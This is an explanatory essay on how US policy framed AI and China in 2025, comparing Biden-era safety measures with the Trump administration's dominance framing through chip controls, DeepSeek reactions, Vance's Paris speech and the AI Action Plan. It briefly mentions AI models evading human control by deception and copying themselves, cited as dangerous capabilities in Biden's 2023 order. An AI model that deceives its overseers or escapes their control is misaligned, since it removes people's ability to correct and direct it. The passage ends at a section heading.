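# How the Trump administration recast AI and China from safety to dominance in 2025, and whether later talks changed that

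## US policy on AI and China before 2025, and how to tell whether a framing has changed

The United States and China are the world's two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). Since the early 2020s, US policy on AI and China has had two strands, competition and risk reduction. To compete, American officials have tried to keep US companies ahead and to keep the most advanced computer chips out of Chinese hands. Risk reduction has meant testing powerful AI systems for dangers and occasionally discussing those dangers with Beijing. President Joe Biden, in office from January 2021 to January 2025, pursued both. Donald Trump, president from 2017 to 2021, returned to office on 20 January 2025, and during that year his administration presented AI chiefly as a contest with China that America must win. How large a change this was depends on what US policy had been before and on what counts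 as a change.

### Two framings and five markers

A framing is a government's account of what the problem is, who the rival or partner is, and what counts as success. One event can fit several framings. If a Chinese company releases a model almost as good as the best American one, an official may present this as a shrinking American lead, which calls for building faster, or as another powerful system that needs testing. Both descriptions can be accurate, but they lead to different policies.

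The safety framing presents AI mainly as a source of risks that governments should test for and reduce, partly by working together. The dominance framing presents AI mainly as a race in which the goal is US leadership over China and caution is a disadvantage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on the rhetoric of the AI race, describes how a national-security framing turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. If opponents of a testing rule can say it helps China, few people will ask whether the tests work.

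Governments usually mix the two framings, so the tone of a speech is a poor guide to whether their framing has changed. Five markers allow a closer comparison.

| Marker | Safety framing | Dominance framing |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | AI that is safe and widely useful | A US lead over China |
| China's role | Partner in reducing risk, even if also a rival | Rival to beat, or customer to keep on US technology |
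| Risks named | Weapons misuse, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Falling behind, theft of technology, overregulation |
| Purpose of safety work | Preventing harm | Helping US products win, or exposing faults in Chinese ones |
| Joint rules with China | Acceptable, at least on narrow subjects | A brake on the leader |

The stated goal is probably the weakest of the five markers, because almost any American president would say that the United States should lead in AI. The purpose of safety work and the attitude to joint rules are better markers, because the two framings lead to different decisions in those areas. A real change should also appear in more than one kind of evidence.

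Speeches are the easiest evidence to find and to over-read. They show what an official wanted a particular audience to hear, and officials may speak differently in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes people who spoke on background with Biden's senior officials and reported that, whatever the public line, every conversation "came back to China". This is second-hand testimony from unnamed officials, but it is a reason not to treat Biden's safety language as proof of what his team cared about most. Official texts are stronger evidence of a settled position, because agencies have argued over the wording and the texts give them duties and deadlines, though the texts can't prove that anyone carried out those duties.

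An institution's work is better evidence of its priorities than its name, because a government can change either one without changing the other. The later renaming of the US AI Safety Institute therefore raises the question of whether its tests changed too. Trade decisions are good evidence of priorities because they cost somebody money, but they are rather poor evidence of motives. A president might block a chip sale to preserve a lead, prevent military misuse or gain leverage in negotiations. Diplomacy shows what a government will agree to with its rival, but each side usually publishes its own account, so the two need to be read together.

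### The chip controls came first

Biden's competitive policy came before his safety policy. Washington had long thought it enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. In a speech on technology strategy on 16 September 2022, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, dropped that approach for advanced logic and memory chips, saying the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

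Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued rules to match. The bureau runs US export controls, which forbid selling listed technology abroad or require a licence for it. The new rules, announced in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), added high-performance computing chips to the control list and required licences for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. Licence applications to supply Chinese-owned plants making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below would face a "presumption of denial", while officials would judge applications for foreign-owned plants in China case by case. Americans also needed a licence to help such plants with their work.

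The officials justified these measures by citing China's military and its police state. They argued that Chinese forces used such chips to build weapons of mass destruction and to speed up military decisions, and that the authorities used them to track citizens. One official also cited China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. Their justification did not include accidents or AI systems escaping human control. The policy was already close to the dominance framing on at least two markers, the goal and China's role, and it was in force before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

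### The safety order, the institute and Bletchley

The main safety measure followed a year later, when Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The first of the eight principles in the Federal Register text, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), is that AI must be safe and secure, which meant testing systems and reducing their risks before use. The order defines "dual-use foundation models" as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control by deception.

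The same document also addresses competition. Biden's second principle was that responsible innovation would let the United States lead in AI. His eighth was that leadership meant more than technical advances, and that Washington should promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". He did not name China there, but he probably meant mainly China.

In the same week, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. AISI was to help develop standards for testing AI models, especially the most advanced ones, and give researchers places to test for emerging risks. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as its first director (Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive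 Leadership*). A year after the order, the Department of Commerce counted about 280 members in an AI safety consortium.

AISI's foreign partners were allies. Its founding announcement mentioned institutes in "ally and partner nations", starting with Britain's, and in May 2024 the Department of Commerce set out plans for a global network of them. The network started that November without China. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) regret this omission in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

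China took part in the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and that such risks call for international cooperation. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), a comparison of more than 40 US and Chinese documents, interprets the US and Chinese signatures as recognition that cooperation on AI safety matters.

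The declaration committed its signatories to little, because it leaves each country to make policy according to its own circumstances and laws. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and AI companies discussed testing models together. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the United States, the European Union and Singapore among the participants, but not China. The United States was willing to sign general principles with China, but kept testing among friendly governments and companies.

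### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that experts from their governments should meet to discuss AI risk. The two governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials kept expectations low. One told reporters that the talks would focus on risk and safety, especially in advanced systems, and would not seek major deals (Radio Free Asia, *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*). Others stressed that US policies were not up for negotiation (Martina and Hunnicutt, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*).

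The two governments' accounts of their 2024 AI talks overlap only a little. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the US delegation advocated safe and trustworthy AI and complained about its misuse, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). According to the Chinese account, translated by Geopolitechs, Beijing's delegates asked for the United Nations to lead on global rules and sternly objected to US "restrictions and pressure". *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports this objection alongside Beijing's earlier attacks on the chip controls. The delegations produced no agreement.

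American explanations attribute the failure to who attended. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. Rush Doshi, who led the effort for Biden, likewise blamed Beijing for choosing its foreign ministry over a technical agency, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*.

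The delegate lists only partly support this. A foreign ministry official led the Chinese side, but both governments' lists also included China's science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator, and the American leaders came from the White House and the State Department. The conflict of aims looks like the better explanation. China wanted to talk about chips, which the United States had ruled out. Singer notes that in 2024 Washington refused to loosen chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety commitments. Biden's policy of competing with China therefore got in the way of his policy on AI risk, and better-matched delegations would not have solved that problem.

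### Biden's last months

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security that combined the two strands more fully than anything before it. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns of losing ground to "strategic competitors" and directs agencies to protect American AI from foreign spies. It also sets two tests of US success, superior technology and leadership in making global norms. It directs AISI to seek, within 180 days, voluntary tests of at least two frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) before their release, to check whether they could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, or carry out malicious actions on their own. The deadline fell in April 2025, under Trump.

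Sullivan (2024) presented the memorandum the same day in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, and his argument complicates the fourth marker. He told officers at the National War College that safety work would help the country move faster because people hesitate to use systems they don't trust, and that early railways ran faster once they had safety standards. Biden's policy still treated preventing harm as a purpose of its own, but his adviser was already presenting safety as a way to compete, so a later official who did the same would not be doing anything new. Sullivan also defended talking to China about AI risk, while insisting that the talks did not lessen US concern about Chinese repression.

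The most concrete result with Beijing came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Sullivan (2024), in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, called it the first such statement by the two countries. He saw no imminent danger of anyone giving an AI control of nuclear weapons, but he valued the agreement as something to build on. When a reporter pointed out that China had declined to join a similar text in Seoul a few months earlier, Sullivan would not explain what had changed.

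It was a modest step. MacCarthy and Schonander describe it as two parallel declarations, in which neither side's restraint depended on the other's and the two sides had only the timing and setting to negotiate. Still, it was a joint position on a military use of AI, which narrowly puts Biden on the safety side of the fifth marker. At the same briefing, Sullivan defended the chip controls and said he would urge Trump's team to keep them.

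Biden's officials had already said that America must lead, called China a rival and defended chip controls, so Trump officials who did the same in 2025 were not introducing a new framing. The framing can be called new only if officials stopped naming loss of control as a danger, gave safety work a purely competitive purpose, or refused to agree to even statements as loose as those of Bletchley and Lima.

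### The officials who took over

Sullivan had told reporters in Lima that he had no assurance Trump would carry the AI agreement forward. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, as the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* record. Besides the president, five people did most to shape or speak for the policy that followed:

- JD Vance became vice president on 20 January 2025.
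- David Sacks, a technology investor, became the White House's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto that month. The order in the Federal Register (2025) made the holder of that post one of three officials in charge of reviewing everything agencies had done under Biden's order.
- Michael Kratsios, a technology official in Trump's first term, became director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in March 2025.
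- Howard Lutnick became commerce secretary in February 2025, with authority over both AISI and the export controls.
- Scott Bessent became treasury secretary in January 2025 and led the American side when the two governments prepared new AI talks in 2026.

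## What officials said: the reaction to DeepSeek and the Paris speech

Trump had been back in office for a week when the Chinese company DeepSeek unsettled the American stock market. His officials' comments on DeepSeek, and JD Vance's speech in Paris two weeks later, are the obvious place to look for a change in how the administration framed AI and China. The famous lines from both are genuine but short, and in several cases the speaker said something different a minute later.

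### Why DeepSeek frightened investors

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, claiming that it was on a par with OpenAI's and had cost a small fraction as much, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The training cost that caused a stir, less than $6 million, was for V3, the December 2024 model on which DeepSeek built R1. It also excluded earlier research and experiments, according to Meyer (2025) in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*. Some people suspected that DeepSeek had more of Nvidia's best chips than it admitted.

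On Monday 27 January DeepSeek's chatbot was the top free app in Apple's US store. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost close to $600 billion in market value that day, the biggest one-day loss for any company in US history, according to DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025).

Nvidia's share price had rested on the belief that anyone who wanted a frontier model must buy enormous numbers of its chips, and that being first was worth the money. R1 suggested that a company could follow close behind the leaders for much less, so spending ten times as much to stay in front might not pay. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford University, gave Meyer roughly this explanation for the fall, but added that nobody really knew whether investors were right. The losses fit his explanation, since Broadcom, which designs chips, fell 17.4%, while Microsoft,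 which buys them, fell only 2.1%.

The timing was awkward for the White House because less than a week earlier Trump had announced a privately funded $500 billion plan to build AI data centres in the United States.

### Trump's two views of DeepSeek

Trump responded that evening at a dinner for House Republicans at his golf resort in Miami. AI takes up about half a page of the 20-page official transcript, GovInfo's *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025). In the sentence that made headlines, he said DeepSeek should be "a wake-up call for our industries", which needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win".

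Most of the passage was more cheerful. Trump said he had been reading about a Chinese company with a faster and much less expensive method of AI. He saw this as an asset, "if it's true", because American companies would also do it and get the same result for less. Just after his wake-up call remark, he said the news "could be very much a positive development". He also recalled Chinese leaders telling him that nobody matched the scientists of Silicon Valley, and he promised that American tech companies would "dominate the future like never before".

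The two views are compatible. If DeepSeek had found a cheaper way to train models, American companies could copy it and do more with it because they had more chips. Trump didn't state that last point, but his promise to dominate seems to depend on something like it.

This was still a mild way to talk about a rival, and Trump was harsher about China elsewhere in the speech, accusing it of essentially taking over the Panama Canal and of wiping out furniture-making in North Carolina. On AI, he described a competitor with a useful idea and named no danger in the technology itself. His only comment on Biden's AI rules, which he had just revoked, was that companies could now concentrate on being the best and not on being "the most woken".

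### Leavitt, Sacks, Lutnick and Johnson

On 28 January, a reporter asked Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, whether Trump saw anything suspicious in DeepSeek's origins or its cost. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karoline Leavitt* (2025), she repeats Trump's remark that DeepSeek was a wake-up call but leaves out his positive remarks about costs. She accused Biden's team of having "sat on their hands" while China developed its AI, and said that Trump believed in "restoring American AI dominance". The National Security Council was looking into what DeepSeek meant for national security.

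Asked in a follow-up whether "restore" implied that the United States had fallen behind, Leavitt said no, then said that Trump was confident of restoring American dominance. Her muddled answer is understandable, because she had to sound both alarmed and confident. According to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025), DeepSeek had shaken a consensus that the United States held a strong lead.

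David Sacks wrote online that R1 "shows that the AI race will be very competitive" and that Americans couldn't be complacent. He also argued that DeepSeek proved Trump right to revoke Biden's safety rules, which he said had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. Meyer points out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. This weakens Sacks's argument considerably, though Biden's rules may still have slowed American companies.

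Howard Lutnick was much harsher about China at his Senate confirmation hearing for commerce secretary on 29 January. "They stole things, they broke in", he said of DeepSeek, according to Nextgov's *Trump's Commerce pick backs light-touch regulation in emerging tech policy* (2025). He promised to be rigorous about restrictions "because we must stay in the lead". He also suggested that DeepSeek had bought "tons" of Nvidia's chips and found ways around US export controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn't 'Above Board'* (2025). China could compete, he said, but it should "stop using our tools to compete with us". Sacks said only that intellectual property theft was possible, according to The News International's *US evaluates effect of China AI app DeepSeek on national security*.

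House Speaker Mike Johnson was not a member of the administration, but he shared a stage with Trump in Miami. He called China a "terrible trading partner" that stole American intellectual property and was now trying to get "a leg up on us on AI", as quoted in Mintz's *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty* (2025). The headline of Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025) contrasted the two men's reactions. Lutnick, whom Trump had nominated, held a view of DeepSeek closer to Johnson's than to Trump's.

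In those three days, administration officials shared the goal of winning but described China differently. Trump talked about a competitor worth copying, Lutnick talked about a thief, and Leavitt mostly blamed Biden. The difference mattered because a government that fears theft will want tighter controls, while one that expects to copy cheaper methods has less reason to hurry. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Meyer that national-security officials were surely less pleased about DeepSeek than people interested in the technology.

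Officials said little about safety. Sacks raised it unprompted, but described it as a handicap. The review that Leavitt mentioned could have covered dangerous capabilities, but she did not say so, and the government tested DeepSeek's models only later. At Lutnick's hearing, Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, asked what would replace the AI Safety Institute, apparently assuming that it had ended when Trump revoked Biden's order. The institute still existed, and Trump had yet to address its future, as Mintz noted the next day.

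Lutnick's answer, in Rev's *Howard Lutnick Confirmation Hearing*, was to think in terms of standards. He said the Commerce Department had set the gold standard in cybersecurity and could do the same for AI with a light enough touch, in a way that would "protect America" and keep AI American-driven. He had told Senate Majority Leader John Thune that such standards would encourage the private sector to be "the dominant winner", according to *Thune Supports Howard Lutnick at Secretary of Commerce Confirmation Hearing* (2025), from Thune's office. Lutnick therefore gave the standards two purposes, protection and winning, much as Sullivan had in 2024. His testimony is not a clear break on the fourth marker, the purpose of safety work. Schatz said afterwards that he still didn't know what the replacement would be.

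What these people left out is limited evidence. They were responding within two days to a market fall and a Chinese rival, and the questions Leavitt was asked about DeepSeek concerned cost, competition and falling behind. Sacks's post is better evidence than the others' silence, because he brought up Biden's safety rules without being asked.

### Vance in Paris

Vance gave his first major policy speech as vice president on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. He had two weeks to prepare and could choose his subject. Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) gives the full text, about 2,360 words.

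Vance began by saying that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which had been the title of an earlier summit. The French hosts had already dropped "safety" from the title, and Shivaram (2025), reporting for NPR, described the summit as becoming "less and less about safety". Some of the shift away from safety had therefore started outside Washington.

Vance then set out four aims:

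1. American AI would remain the world's gold standard, and the United States would be other countries' partner of choice.
2. Governments should avoid excessive regulation, which could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".
3. American AI would stay free of ideological bias and would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship".
4. AI policy would favour workers, and AI would create jobs in the United States.

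On the first aim, he said that the United States had every part of the AI stack, meaning the layers an AI service needs, from chips to applications. He said the administration would make sure that companies built the most powerful systems in America with American chips. He also said he wanted partners and asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI and not strangle it. He clearly wanted weak international rules, but he did not reject them altogether.

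His examples of bad rules were the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the GDPR, its data protection law. He said the cost of complying with the GDPR had led some small firms to block European users altogether. He also said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its tech companies. His complaints were about content moderation and compliance costs. He never mentioned the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, which had been in force since August 2024, and he did not discuss any rule for testing dangerous models.

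He then turned to energy and made his sharpest remark on safety, saying that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He argued that the people who demand the most aggressive regulation are very often the companies already on top, so when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit.

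The question is fair, because a large company can absorb legal costs that would sink a small one. But a company that asks for a rule out of self-interest may still be right that the rule would prevent harm. Not all the incumbents were asking for more regulation, either. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was at the same summit, said that Europeans "don't have to regulate more" (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*).

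Vance warned about authoritarian states under the third aim, after mocking image generators that had drawn a black George Washington. He said hostile foreign adversaries had used AI to rewrite history, spy on users and censor speech. He also said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services, and that the administration would block such efforts, "full stop". He told the delegates that partnering with such regimes "never pays off in the long-term", and gave subsidised security cameras and 5G equipment as examples. A country that bought them, he said, was chaining itself to "an authoritarian master" that wanted to get inside its information infrastructure. He named no country, but the examples point to China.

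After a long passage on jobs, he finished by describing how he had held the sabre of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution, while in Paris. Weapons like it, he said, are dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". He argued that if governments held back on AI because it might be dangerous, they would put at risk what Lafayette and the American founders had begun. He then added a concession that many accounts of the speech leave out, saying this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters".

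Vance's sword comparison suggests that he had misuse in mind, since a sword can fall into the wrong hands but cannot escape its owner's control. Biden's 2023 order had listed evading human control as one of three dangerous abilities a model might have. In his fifteen-minute speech, Vance discussed misuse by hostile governments and the downsides of holding back, but did not mention AI systems acting against the people who run them. His list of risks was narrower than the order's, and because this was a prepared speech about AI, it is firmer evidence on the third marker than anything in the DeepSeek comments.

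### Was the target Europe or China?

Journalists and commentators emphasized different parts of Vance's Paris speech. AP's *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation in his first* (2025) stressed the pressure on Europeans. Fox News (2025) gave more space to ideological bias and foreign adversaries. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, identified the European Union, Big Tech and the Chinese Communist Party as the speech's three targets.

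The word counts below are a rough check. They cover only what Vance said, because the transcript's web page also repeats words such as "safety" and "regulation" in its topic labels.

| Words | Uses | How Vance used them |
|---|---|---|
| worker, workers | 7 | Mostly promises about jobs and wages |
| regulation, regulations | 6 | Mostly complaints; 11 uses with "overregulation", "deregulatory" and "regulatory" |
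| safety | 5 | Four dismissive or suspicious, one the closing concession |
| authoritarian | 4 | Three about foreign regimes, one about censorship |
| leader, leaders | 4 | Two about the US position, two about people |
| opportunity | 3 | His stated subject |
| EU, European | 3 | Two about EU rules, one an appeal to "European friends" |
| adversaries | 2 | Unnamed |
| China, Chinese | 0 | |
| lead | 0 | |

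Vance's speech addressed China, but a word count misses this because he didn't name the country. His passage about cameras and 5G equipment makes no sense unless it is about China. The count also overstates his criticism of regulation, since three of the eleven uses in the wider regulation group are favourable, including his praise for America's "open regulatory environment". The zero count for "lead" doesn't show that leadership wasn't a goal, because Vance twice called the United States the leader and promised to keep it that way.

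In his Paris speech, Vance spent roughly 255 words on foreign and EU rules and roughly 230 on authoritarian regimes, about a tenth of the speech each. By length, neither was clearly the main target.

Vance wanted different things from Europe and China. He was asking the Europeans in the room to change their laws. He asked nothing of China, but he was asking the Europeans and everyone else present not to buy from it. His complaints about regulation also extended well beyond the passage on Europe to energy, start-ups and the motives of large companies. So regulation was probably his main target, with Europe as the example he was willing to name and China as the competing supplier.

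Vance never mentioned DeepSeek in his Paris speech, though it was the obvious example of a cheap Chinese product. He may have been hinting at it when he warned about deals that seem "too good to be true" and quoted the Silicon Valley saying that people who don't pay for a product are the product. If so, he saw DeepSeek quite differently from Trump, who had welcomed its low price.

On the second marker, China's role, this puts Vance firmly in the dominance framing. But the count is a reason not to summarise the speech as a call to beat China. A delegate unfamiliar with American politics might have thought it was about jobs and European regulation.

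### The declaration that Washington and London did not sign

More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration. The United States was "noticeably absent", Adamson and Madhani reported. Britain did not sign either.

The signatories promised to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, and trustworthy", as quoted by Adamson and Madhani. The signatories also called for AI that was sustainable "for people and the planet", and for protecting gender equality and linguistic diversity, among other things.

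In his speech, Vance did not mention the declaration or explain why the United States did not sign it. He did complain about governments and non-profit organisations pushing "social agendas through AI". That suggests which parts of the text he disliked, but does not confirm it. Britain did not sign either, and its government gave reasons. A spokesperson said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions about national security. Britain therefore objected partly because the text did too little about a serious risk, which shows that a government could refuse to sign and still care about safety.

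The missing American signature is still some evidence on the fifth marker, joint rules with China. The United States and China both signed the same general statement at Bletchley in 2023. In Paris, China signed another set of general pledges and the United States did not. But the Bletchley signatories had warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models, while much of the Paris text was about access, inclusion and sustainability. The missing signature suggests that the administration disliked those aims. It is much weaker evidence about whether Trump would reject an agreement with Beijing limited to dangerous AI, which nobody had offered him in Paris.

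### How others answered Vance

Vance's American supporters liked the speech's move away from AI safety, which its opening lines had signalled. Three weeks later, Michael Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue (Richards, 2025). The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised him for rejecting European-style precaution in favour of "permissionless innovation", the idea that companies should not need approval before trying something new. Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, also thought Vance was putting innovation above regulation and international accords, so there was little dispute about what the speech meant on this point.

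The reply came mainly from Europeans at the summit. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that AI "needs the confidence of the people and has to be safe". This is close to Sullivan's argument of 2024. If people are slow to use systems they don't trust, some safety work speeds adoption, and a government that wants to win should fund it. Vance assumed instead that safety work takes time and money away from building. His evidence was the cost of complying with EU laws. That cost is real, but it is little guide to the cost of testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Von der Leyen offered no measurements either.

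Admiral Pierre Vandier, a NATO commander, raised a blunter objection, which Vance did not answer in his speech. Vandier told Adamson and Madhani that "we will have to find ways to control AI" or else lose control of everything.

The Europeans defended caution but also wanted to compete. Von der Leyen promised in the same speech to cut red tape, and announced that a European programme had reached €200 billion in AI investment. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, wanted global rules but also declared, "We're in the race". The Chinese vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, said that Beijing wanted to help set global rules, while Chinese officials attacked Western limits on access to AI. All these governments were competing, but Vance stood out because he presented safety as an obstacle.

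It is harder to know how far Trump, Lutnick and Vance meant what they said, because each had reasons for saying it that had little to do with a settled AI policy. Trump was entertaining his own party, Lutnick needed senators' votes, and Vance was pressing Europeans over laws that American companies had long disliked. But Lutnick and Vance also made promises that later events could test. Lutnick said he would enforce restrictions rigorously to keep the United States ahead, and Vance said the administration would "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities". The promises required no sacrifice when they were made in January and February 2025, but keeping them would mean turning down Chinese customers for American chips.

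## What the official documents say: the January 2025 order and the July 2025 AI Action Plan

The administration set out its AI policy in two documents: Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January 2025, and the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July. The order came four days before Nvidia's shares fell, so the goal of dominance was not a reaction to DeepSeek. The Plan followed a public consultation and months of comments from agencies, so it carries more weight than the early speeches.

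### The revocation and the January order

On 20 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The list included Biden's AI order alongside orders on subjects such as COVID-19 vaccination and sanctions over the West Bank. Trump justified the cancellations by attacking diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism". He gave no reason that concerned AI, so the revocation alone is poor evidence of what he thought about AI risk. He also told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda, which would have included the AI memorandum of October 2024.

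The main practical loss was a set of reporting duties for companies. The Biden White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their training plans, protections against theft and safety test results. Until the department chose another threshold, this covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. At first, companies had to include any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software flaws and a model's ability to copy itself.

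Biden had also asked for a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Trump's revocation withdrew that instruction too, although it fit his own officials' concerns about adversaries.

Three days later, Trump gave his reasons in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global dominance in AI. Trump wanted this dominance to serve national security, economic competitiveness and human flourishing. Biden had written of leadership, which he said included building safeguards and promoting them abroad. "Dominance" is a stronger word because, unlike "leadership", it hardly fits a country's role in a common effort.

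The order is less than two pages long. It names no rival country and no danger from the technology, and the only fault in AI systems it mentions is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Its most important part is probably the review of agencies' work under Biden's order. Sacks and the president's science and national security advisers had to look for actions that conflicted with dominance or obstructed it. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. The order did not require anyone to consider whether an action prevented harm. But safety measures that did not obstruct dominance could stay, which left room for the AI Safety Institute.

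### Ten thousand comments

The order gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. On 6 February, the government asked the public for ideas, and by 15 March it had 10,068 valid responses, according to NITRD, the federal computing-research office that helped run the consultation. The White House had already set the goal. Its *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) stated that the plan would sustain and enhance American dominance, and invited policy ideas for the plan.

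*AI in every home*, an analysis published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares the comments with the finished Plan. Some 755 came from companies, universities, nonprofits and other organisations, and more than 9,000 from individuals. Many organisations wanted AI education, more electricity for data centres and cooperation between government and business, all of which the Plan provides for. Nearly all the individuals were worried about companies training models on copyrighted work, but the Plan doesn't mention copyright. Organisations also often asked for a national privacy law and guardrails on high-risk uses, and the Plan includes neither, though even some organisations that agreed with the administration's approach saw a need for guardrails. The White House made "woke AI" a priority, although only a few organisations had done so.

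Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, an adviser in the White House science office, as the main staff drafter. In *America's AI Action Plan*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball called the public's input "essential" and warmly credited the agencies that had commented on drafts. IAPP's comparison suggests that the public influenced the plan's methods more than its goals.

Ball also explained that the drafters had kept to steps that agencies could take within one to three years with their existing money and legal powers. A privacy law would need Congress, so its absence from the Plan is weak evidence of what officials wanted. The lack of duties on developers is harder to excuse, because Biden had imposed his reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, without a new law, and Trump's drafters could have tried the same.

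### The three pillars

Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser, signed the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). They open it by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They argue that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits, and they compare this to winning the space race.

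The comparison is shaky because the space race had a finish line on the Moon, and the three men don't define one for AI. If the size of the ecosystem decides the winner, a country could win by selling the most AI without having the best model. They want both but don't explain which matters more if the two conflict.

The complete text of the recommendations, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an online archive copy, has 30 chapters grouped into three pillars:

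1. Accelerate AI Innovation, with 15 chapters, is mostly about removing obstacles and spreading the use of AI. Agencies would repeal rules that hinder AI and consider a state's AI laws before giving it AI-related money. Other chapters cover openly downloadable models, retraining for workers, scientific data and the armed forces' use of AI.
2. Build American AI Infrastructure, with eight chapters, would speed up permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants, and open federal land to them. It also covers cybersecurity and what to do when AI systems fail.
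3. Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security, with seven chapters, combines exports to friendly countries with tighter controls on adversaries. Testing frontier models for weapons risks is also in this pillar, as is biosecurity.

Two of the main safety chapters therefore come under a heading about diplomacy and security, next to export controls. This placement suggests that the White House wanted people to see them as matters of diplomacy and security.

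### Where the Plan names China and adversaries

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio name China in only three places in the AI Action Plan's 30 chapters, and not at all in their introduction. Otherwise they write of "adversaries", "strategic rivals" or "countries of concern". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes the policy as about "the race with China", and this is surely right. But the vaguer terms let officials decide later whom a restriction covers.

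The AI Action Plan says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. It calls this a "troubling trend" that America must change to achieve AI dominance. The plan recommends building more at home, which would make sense regardless of China because data centres need the electricity anyway.

#### Testing Chinese models

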